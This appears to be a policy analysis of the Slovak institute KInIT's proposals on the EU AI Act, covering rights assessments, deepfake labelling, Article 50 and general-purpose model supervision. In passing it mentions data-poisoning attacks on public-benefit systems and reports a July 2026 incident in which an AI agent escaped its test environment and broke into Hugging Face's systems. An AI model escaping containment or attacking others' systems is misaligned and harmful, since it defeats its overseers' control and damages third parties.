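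KInIT may also have attached the duty to the wrong systems. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) defends ethics audits on the ground that most AI systems are not high-risk and that a legal use can still deserve scrutiny. On this view, ethics is most useful for the systems with the fewest requirements under the Act, but a conformity assessment covers only high-risk systems, which already have the most.

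### What the legislators adopted instead

They divided the subject among several provisions, and only the one on fundamental rights requires a separate assessment.

| | Who acts | Subject | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| KInIT's demand | Providers of high-risk systems | Ethical risks | Yes |
| Recital 27 | Nobody in particular | Seven principles from the 2019 ethics guidelines | No |
| Article 27 | Some deployers of high-risk systems | Effects on fundamental rights | Yes |
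| Article 95 | Companies that join a code of conduct | Ethics guidelines, environment, accessibility and other topics | No |

Recital 27 covers the same seven topics as ALTAI, but it cites the guidelines and does not name ALTAI. It recommends the principles as a basis for codes of conduct.

Article 27 comes closest to what KInIT wanted. Before first using a high-risk system, a deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will supervise the system and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then notify the regulator of the results. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. The bank in Bratislava would have to assess its credit-scoring system, but not the CV-ranking tool it uses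 to hire staff.

The legislators thus accepted the idea of a compulsory assessment but changed its subject from ethics to rights. Providers must also manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights under Article 9. The change to rights answers much of the complaint about vagueness, because courts have long experience of deciding what counts as discrimination or a violation of privacy. It loses little on topics such as privacy and fairness, which Moraes matches to rights in the Charter, but it leaves out questions that no right clearly covers, such as the one about recruiters who stop reading.

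In *Between Principle and Practice*, Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2026) assess the adopted Act against "digital humanism", a set of principles holding that technology should protect people and the environment and strengthen democracy. They credit the Act for its attention to fundamental rights but find that the Act only partially fulfils these principles.

### Cybersecurity and technical standards

Mesarčík's later work is more practical. In 2024, he and Šimko examined what the adopted Act means for cybersecurity in public administration. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Providers must deal with some attacks specific to AI, such as poisoning the training data or a ready-made component, designing inputs that cause the model to make mistakes, or extracting confidential information.

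Annex III includes systems that help public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits. A fraudster might deceive such a system without breaking into it, by getting enough false records into its training data that it learns to approve people like him. The paper concludes that Slovakia's cybersecurity rules for public administration have to take account of the AI Act, and leaves the detailed changes to a second part.

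A high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. According to AI Office (2025) slides, such products will need only one conformity assessment, by default under the AI Act. How well this works depends on the underlying standards, which have gaps. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the group drafting a security standard for web browsers had agreed to leave out browsers with built-in AI agents.

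Mesarčík next wrote an article on standards with Michal Rampášek and Jozef Andraško, scheduled for a journal's April 2025 issue. According to Comenius University Bratislava's *Publishing an article in a prestigious foreign journal!* (2024), their research points to the growing legal importance of harmonised standards even where they are not mandatory. For facial recognition, a provider that fully applies the official standards may carry out its own conformity assessment, but one that does not must bring in a notified body, which adds time and expense.

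Relying on technical standards gives considerable power to the private organisations that write them. The Weizenbaum Institute warns that large corporations can dominate the process because the wider consultation is not binding. Slovakia had already objected in its 2021 comments to reducing the protection of health and fundamental rights to technical standards where these are inadequate. Cybersecurity suits technical standards better than human dignity does, but even there *The risk of unreliable standards* argues that systems will be resilient only if the standards are comprehensive, transparent and up to date.

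The main problem for now is that the standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, was due to go out for comment in August 2025 but went out in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. Even then, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains, providers can rely on a standard to presume compliance only after it is published in the EU's Official Journal.

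### AI in medical devices

KInIT's June 2024 paper *Healthcare Innovation and Artificial Intelligence in European Union*, by Shebanova, Mesarčík and Slosiarová, discusses devices that must satisfy both the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation. Its summary describes medical devices that use AI as high-risk. But under the Act, these devices are high-risk only if they need an outside body's approval, and the makers of many of the simplest devices certify them on their own.

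The paper calls on the Commission to explain how a manufacturer can combine the risk management that the two laws require. It also calls on member states to set up regulatory sandboxes for healthcare, where companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. Small companies and start-ups would get priority and financial help to comply.

Their most original proposal is an "anticipatory" assessment for devices that keep learning, in which assessors approve the learning method and the controls on the data in advance instead of judging the outputs at one moment. If a hospital's software for reading X-rays improves as it sees more patients, for example, they expect the medical device rules to require repeated assessments as it changes. The AI Act already goes some way towards the proposal, since changes that the provider defined in advance and the first assessment covered do not count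 as a substantial modification.

Such an approval would spare manufacturers much repetition, but a sound learning method can still produce a worse device. If most of the new X-rays come from older patients, the software may become less accurate for children even as its average accuracy rises. Someone with the power to withdraw the approval would have to keep testing the results for each group of patients.

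## Deepfakes, disinformation and general-purpose models

The 2021 proposal classed CV-ranking tools as high-risk but not deepfake tools, whose users only had to disclose that the content was artificial. KInIT wanted the law to classify deepfakes as high-risk and to cover machine-written text as well. In 2023, it addressed the large models that could by then produce both.

### Why KInIT doubted labels

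A disclosure rule relies on people discounting content that is labelled. Mesarčík and colleagues gave two psychological reasons to doubt that they will. People find information more believable when they recognise it, even if fact-checkers have disputed it. They also favour information they can process quickly, an effect called processing fluency. A realistic video of a well-known politician benefits from both effects, so a viewer may read the label and still believe the video.

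The authors also thought the draft was inconsistent. It classed some systems as high-risk because they might damage people's prospects or rights, but it left out deepfakes, which had already done such damage through revenge porn and the harassment of women. It also regulated police tools for detecting deepfakes more strictly than the tools that make them.

The psychological evidence supports only part of KInIT's demand. The study KInIT cites on familiarity concerns fake news, not deepfakes. Even if labels are weak, high-risk status would not necessarily work better. A conformity assessment covers matters such as data and documentation, and good documentation doesn't protect a viewer who trusts a familiar face. High-risk status would help if it made providers build in safeguards, such as refusing to imitate real people without their consent, but KInIT proposed no such requirement. It wanted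 society to decide which deepfakes are acceptable and did not define them itself.

Several experts have since expressed similar doubts about labels. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at Interface, who argues that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab adds that the propaganda effect of an image is often more dangerous than any factual deception. Čejková, in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, describes a false AI-generated news report about a Czech cardiologist. The profile that posted it is active again and still spreads manipulated content. She wants platforms to show that their countermeasures work. These expert judgements and this single case do not measure how much a label changes what viewers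 believe.

KInIT conceded that deepfakes are not inherently harmful, and the case for requiring only disclosure starts from that point. A film studio may use one to make an actor look younger, and a satirist may use one to mock a minister. High-risk status would burden the makers of these tools however their customers used them. A label also leaves the content in circulation, so no authority has to decide which satire is acceptable. Hacker (2023) argued in *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, written for the German parliament, that harmful use of AI output seems to be the exception.

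Disclosure is a sensible default for most of these uses, but it fails where the harm doesn't depend on deception. A pornographic deepfake humiliates the woman it depicts even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### A general duty of transparency

KInIT's complaint about transparency went beyond deepfakes. For most AI applications, the draft required little more than telling people they were dealing with a machine, and its rule on artificial content left out text. Existing law did not fill the gap. Lawyers still disagreed about the scope of the GDPR's article on automated decisions, and many companies assumed it did not apply to them. A 2019 regulation required online platforms to explain their rankings, but mainly to benefit business users.

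The authors also admitted, as researchers, that nobody could yet make AI fully transparent. They therefore suggested a "general clause" requiring transparency, with the specifics left to delegated acts. The Commission could then have demanded better explanations as techniques improved.

This would have avoided tying the law to the methods of 2021. But until the Commission acted, companies would have had a duty without knowing what it required. The treaty's limit on delegation is less of an obstacle here than it was for new areas in Annex III, because the Act itself would have contained the duty.

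The legislators wrote specific duties instead. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, which partly addresses KInIT's concern about how people can challenge automated decisions. Article 50 covers chatbots and AI-generated content.

### Article 50 and the code on marking

The main duties in Article 50 are these:

| Who | Duty | Main exception |
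|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | This is obvious |
| Provider of a system that generates content | Mark the output so that software can detect it | The system only helps with standard editing |
| Deployer who makes a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial | Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a discreet disclosure |
| Deployer who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that it is artificial | A person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

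The rule in the last row partly meets KInIT's demand on text. A website that publishes automatically written election news must label it, but a newspaper does not have to label an AI draft if an editor checks it and takes responsibility for it. The exception makes sense for the newspaper because readers know whom to hold responsible. However, a propaganda site can also employ an editor, and the exception does not require the text to be true.

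McNamee points out that satire that is obvious on a comedian's page may look like news once someone reposts it. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duties under Article 50. McNamee expects some publishers to misuse this exemption, though he cites a German case in which the court rejected a similar defence from unpaid publishers of Russian broadcasts.

The details are in guidelines of July 2026 and a voluntary code. Independent experts drew up the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). One part covers how providers should mark content, and the other covers how deployers should label it. The Commission has also designed three optional icons: one for any AI involvement, one for fully generated content and one for human work that AI has partly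 altered.

KInIT's psychological objection, that people find a familiar face more credible, does not apply to the machine-readable marks, because these are meant for software used by platforms and researchers. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, describes how Anthropic, a signatory of the code, embeds an invisible watermark in text from its newer Claude models and attaches information about origin to files. But a screenshot or a change of file format can be enough to lose track of where content came from. Kovalchuk also warns that politicians may dismiss genuine footage because it lacks a watermark.

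### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The new ban on non-consensual intimate images goes further than labelling requirements. The Commission's omnibus proposal did not include it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced the ban in its March 2026 negotiating position, and Parliament included a similar one in its own position.

The preamble to the EU's amending law exempts from the ban cartoonish images, images made with the explicit consent of the person shown, and legitimate medical uses. A company that offers a general image generator can comply by taking reasonable precautions, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering the output. The legislators acknowledge that the ban interferes with freedom of expression, and justify the interference partly by the ban's narrow scope.

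The law is now stricter on these images than KInIT's proposal, because a provider can sell a high-risk system after a conformity assessment but may not sell a banned one. Most political deepfakes still need only marks and labels. In 2021 KInIT asked for a line between acceptable and unacceptable deepfakes, and the legislators have in effect begun to draw it.

### Disinformation

The damage done by disinformation, including deepfakes, depends on how it is distributed as well as how it is produced. Mesarčík, Moro and colleagues (2022) examined distribution in *Analysis of selected regulations proposed by the European Commission*, a KInIT study commissioned by Miriam Lexmann, a Slovak member of the European Parliament. They asked whether the draft AI Act and the draft Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, would be effective against disinformation.

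They found that the draft AI Act neither banned platforms from helping disinformation spread nor classed their systems as high-risk, and they repeated KInIT's demand to add the attention economy to Annex III. The Digital Services Act mostly dealt with illegal content, and disinformation is often legal. The authors saw that regulating harmful but legal content could restrict free expression and give platforms too much power. They therefore preferred indirect measures:

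- **Choice:** platforms would ask users at first contact whether they want personalised recommendations.
- **Openness:** platforms would disclose what information their recommender systems use and what goals they pursue, such as keeping people watching.
- **Labels:** platforms would mark unverified or unverifiable content.
- **Outside audits:** auditors would run automated accounts that pose as users and record what the platform recommends to them.

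KInIT thus recommended labels months after criticising them, but its 2021 objection was to relying on labels alone. The audits are the most useful of these measures because they test what a platform does without requiring anyone to rule on individual posts. The authors worried that the Digital Services Act did not make audit results binding enough.

Mesarčík and Slosiarová (2025), in *Regulating AI for a truthful tomorrow*, returned to the subject after the AI Act's adoption. They reviewed the literature to identify how people use AI to create, spread and counter misleading information. They then assessed the Act's potential to regulate both the malicious and the beneficial uses. Assessing both is useful because rules aimed at propagandists may also restrict fact-checkers.

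The Act's provisions apply to typical uses as follows:

| Use | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Deepfake of an election candidate | Marking and disclosure under Article 50 |
| Automatically written false news | The same, unless someone reviews it and takes editorial responsibility |
| Messages that exploit voters' psychological weaknesses | Banned if manipulative and significantly harmful; high-risk if intended to influence votes |
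| Feed that recommends false posts | Mostly the Digital Services Act |
| Tool that helps fact-checkers find fakes | Usually no specific duties |

The Act regulates the beneficial uses lightly. The adopted Annex III no longer lists police tools for detecting deepfakes as high-risk. The malicious uses are harder to control because many of the people behind them will ignore the law. Kovalchuk notes that much of the disinformation aimed at Europe comes from Russia and China, and that anyone can run a modified open model on private computers, where its provider can't see it.

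Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, studied deepfakes, psychological targeting and bot networks, and concluded that the Act only partially addresses hidden manipulation. He criticises the vague notion of "significant harm" and the broad exemptions from Article 50. The first criticism is convincing for elections, where a thousand messages may each shift a voter slightly without any one of them causing significant harm.

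### The 2023 position on generative AI

The 2021 proposal did not explicitly class generative AI as high-risk. The Council's December 2022 position already included rules for general-purpose AI, and Parliament drafted its own after ChatGPT became popular. Mesarčík discussed Parliament's draft on Slovak public television when its key committees voted in May 2023. According to KInIT's *Matúš Mesarčík in the Media*, the topics included AI-generated content and whether the law would address all the risks. He also discussed the importance of authorities that ensure compliance in a podcast.

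That October, Mesarčík, Slosiarová and colleagues set out KInIT's position in *Stance on the regulation of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Much of it resembles *Stance on the Ethical Questions of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2023 statement by Slovakia's Permanent Committee on Ethics and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (CERAI). The overlap is unsurprising, because in 2021 Bieliková chaired that committee and Podroužek was a member.

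The Council defined general-purpose AI by functions such as image recognition, answering questions and translation. KInIT objected that a program can translate without being able to do anything else. Parliament used the term "foundation models" for models trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. KInIT feared that providers would read such vague terms narrowly to escape the rules. Hacker agreed that "general-purpose AI system" was too vague but preferred Parliament's term, which computer scientists already used. The adopted definition still refers to "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Commission's 2025 guidelines are more concrete. They treat training with more than 10^23 calculations and the ability to generate language, images or video, together, as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

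KInIT wanted chatbots to display a warning throughout each conversation that the user was dealing with a machine and that its output might be false. The reason, according to CERAI, was that people treat chatbots as human and that some people in difficult situations had killed themselves after talking to one. Article 50 requires a notice that the user is dealing with a machine, by the first interaction at the latest, but no warning about accuracy. A permanent warning could help someone who starts to treat the program as a friend, but users may stop noticing it. Böswald's point about persuasion and KInIT's own doubts about labels also apply here.

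KInIT wanted providers to document where their training data came from. CERAI would have given regulators this information with no exception for trade secrets. Hacker supported disclosing copyrighted works but warned against making a developer check the legal status of 20 million images. He thought it should be enough to list works that might be protected and let their authors decide whether to act. His solution is practical and would also satisfy much of KInIT's demand.

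CERAI wanted outside bodies to assess all generative AI before release. KInIT asked for third-party audits only if a model or system was intended for a high-risk area. Hacker went further than KInIT and wanted risk management to apply to specific uses, because assessing every hypothetical risk of a model would be expensive and favour the largest companies. Muller, another expert who submitted evidence to the German parliament, gave a reason to examine the models themselves, saying that when a few models inform more and more decisions, their biases spread throughout society.

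KInIT's compromise keeps costs down, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Its provider could avoid an audit by saying the model was not intended for hiring, even if recruiters used it every day.

KInIT's last proposal, know-your-customer checks, would partly close this gap. Banks must identify their clients to prevent money laundering, and KInIT wanted AI providers to make similar checks to ensure that customers follow the providers' instructions and do not use the models to abuse human rights. A provider that had forbidden use in hiring would then have to notice that a customer was a recruitment agency. The checks would cost small providers money and reduce customers' privacy, and they would not work for models that anyone can download.

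### Present harms or future catastrophes

KInIT wanted legislators to focus on existing risks, and named transparency, bias, privacy, human oversight and sustainability. CERAI more bluntly called talk of human extinction a distraction from more pressing problems, and rejected the pause in training large models that an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had proposed that spring. Hacker's list of urgent issues also began with data protection and discrimination.

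The argument for this order is that regulators have limited time and already know that biased systems harm people. But a regulator that waits for evidence of a catastrophe may get it too late to prevent one. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on severe risks, told Soares that nobody should ignore biological risks or loss of control because there has been no visible "warning shot".

An incident in July 2026 strengthened her case. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Next Web called it the first documented case of an agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it brought a risk that CERAI had considered speculative closer to what KInIT classed as existing risks. Bias is no less urgent as a result, and the adopted Act does not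 force a choice between the two, since it sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and further duties for the most powerful.

### What the Act requires of model providers

Articles 51 to 55 contain these duties:

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| 51 | A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training calculations, or if the Commission designates it |
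| 52 | The provider must notify the Commission of such a model and may argue that it poses no systemic risk |
| 53 | All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data; most must also document the model and inform companies that build on it |
| 54 | Most providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it |
| 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack |

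A public summary of training data contains less than the record of sources KInIT wanted, but anyone can read it. Articles 53 and 55 do not require know-your-customer checks. They also do not require an outside audit before release just because a customer will use the model in a high-risk area.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission said companies that do not sign can expect more scrutiny. Soares names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Although the code is voluntary, Meta must still show in another way that it complies with the Act's articles.

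Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see these rules as a shift from reacting to technology towards anticipating it. But they question whether authorities can enforce the rules, which depends largely on the AI Office.

### Who should supervise the models

In 2021, KInIT wanted a more active EU body that would guide national authorities and hear appeals in cases about large-scale AI systems. Its main example was social media algorithms, which operate across borders, and it doubted that every member state had the money and staff to supervise them. KInIT pointed to the European Data Protection Board, which can settle disputes between national regulators over which of them has jurisdiction. It also wanted a time limit on the new body's guidance.

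General-purpose models strengthened this argument, because one company may supply the same model to all 27 member states, and it makes little sense for 27 authorities to examine it separately. In 2023 KInIT therefore favoured the European Commission as the supervisor of foundation models and generative AI. Its reasoning about scale had not changed, but the EU body of 2021 would have reviewed national decisions, whereas the Commission would make the decisions itself.

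The adopted Act follows the 2023 position for models. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. These evaluations provide some of the outside scrutiny KInIT wanted, but they take place at the Office's initiative and not as a routine step before release.

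The division of labour was more contentious for AI systems than for models. According to a negotiating document from the Council of the EU (2026), five political issues were still open in April 2026, including the AI Office's powers over systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The omnibus settled this question in the Office's favour for most such systems.

Central supervision has two weaknesses. The first is limited staff. Soares reports that in July 2026 the Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget, and Touzet recommends that the Office concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The second weakness is political pressure. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American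 companies and threatened retaliation. The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy, so unlike an independent agency, it has a reason to go easy on American AI companies.

The appeal authority suggested in 2021 exists only in a limited form. Under Article 81, if one country's authority acts against an AI system and another country's authority objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. A company or citizen who disagrees with a national authority has to go to a national court.
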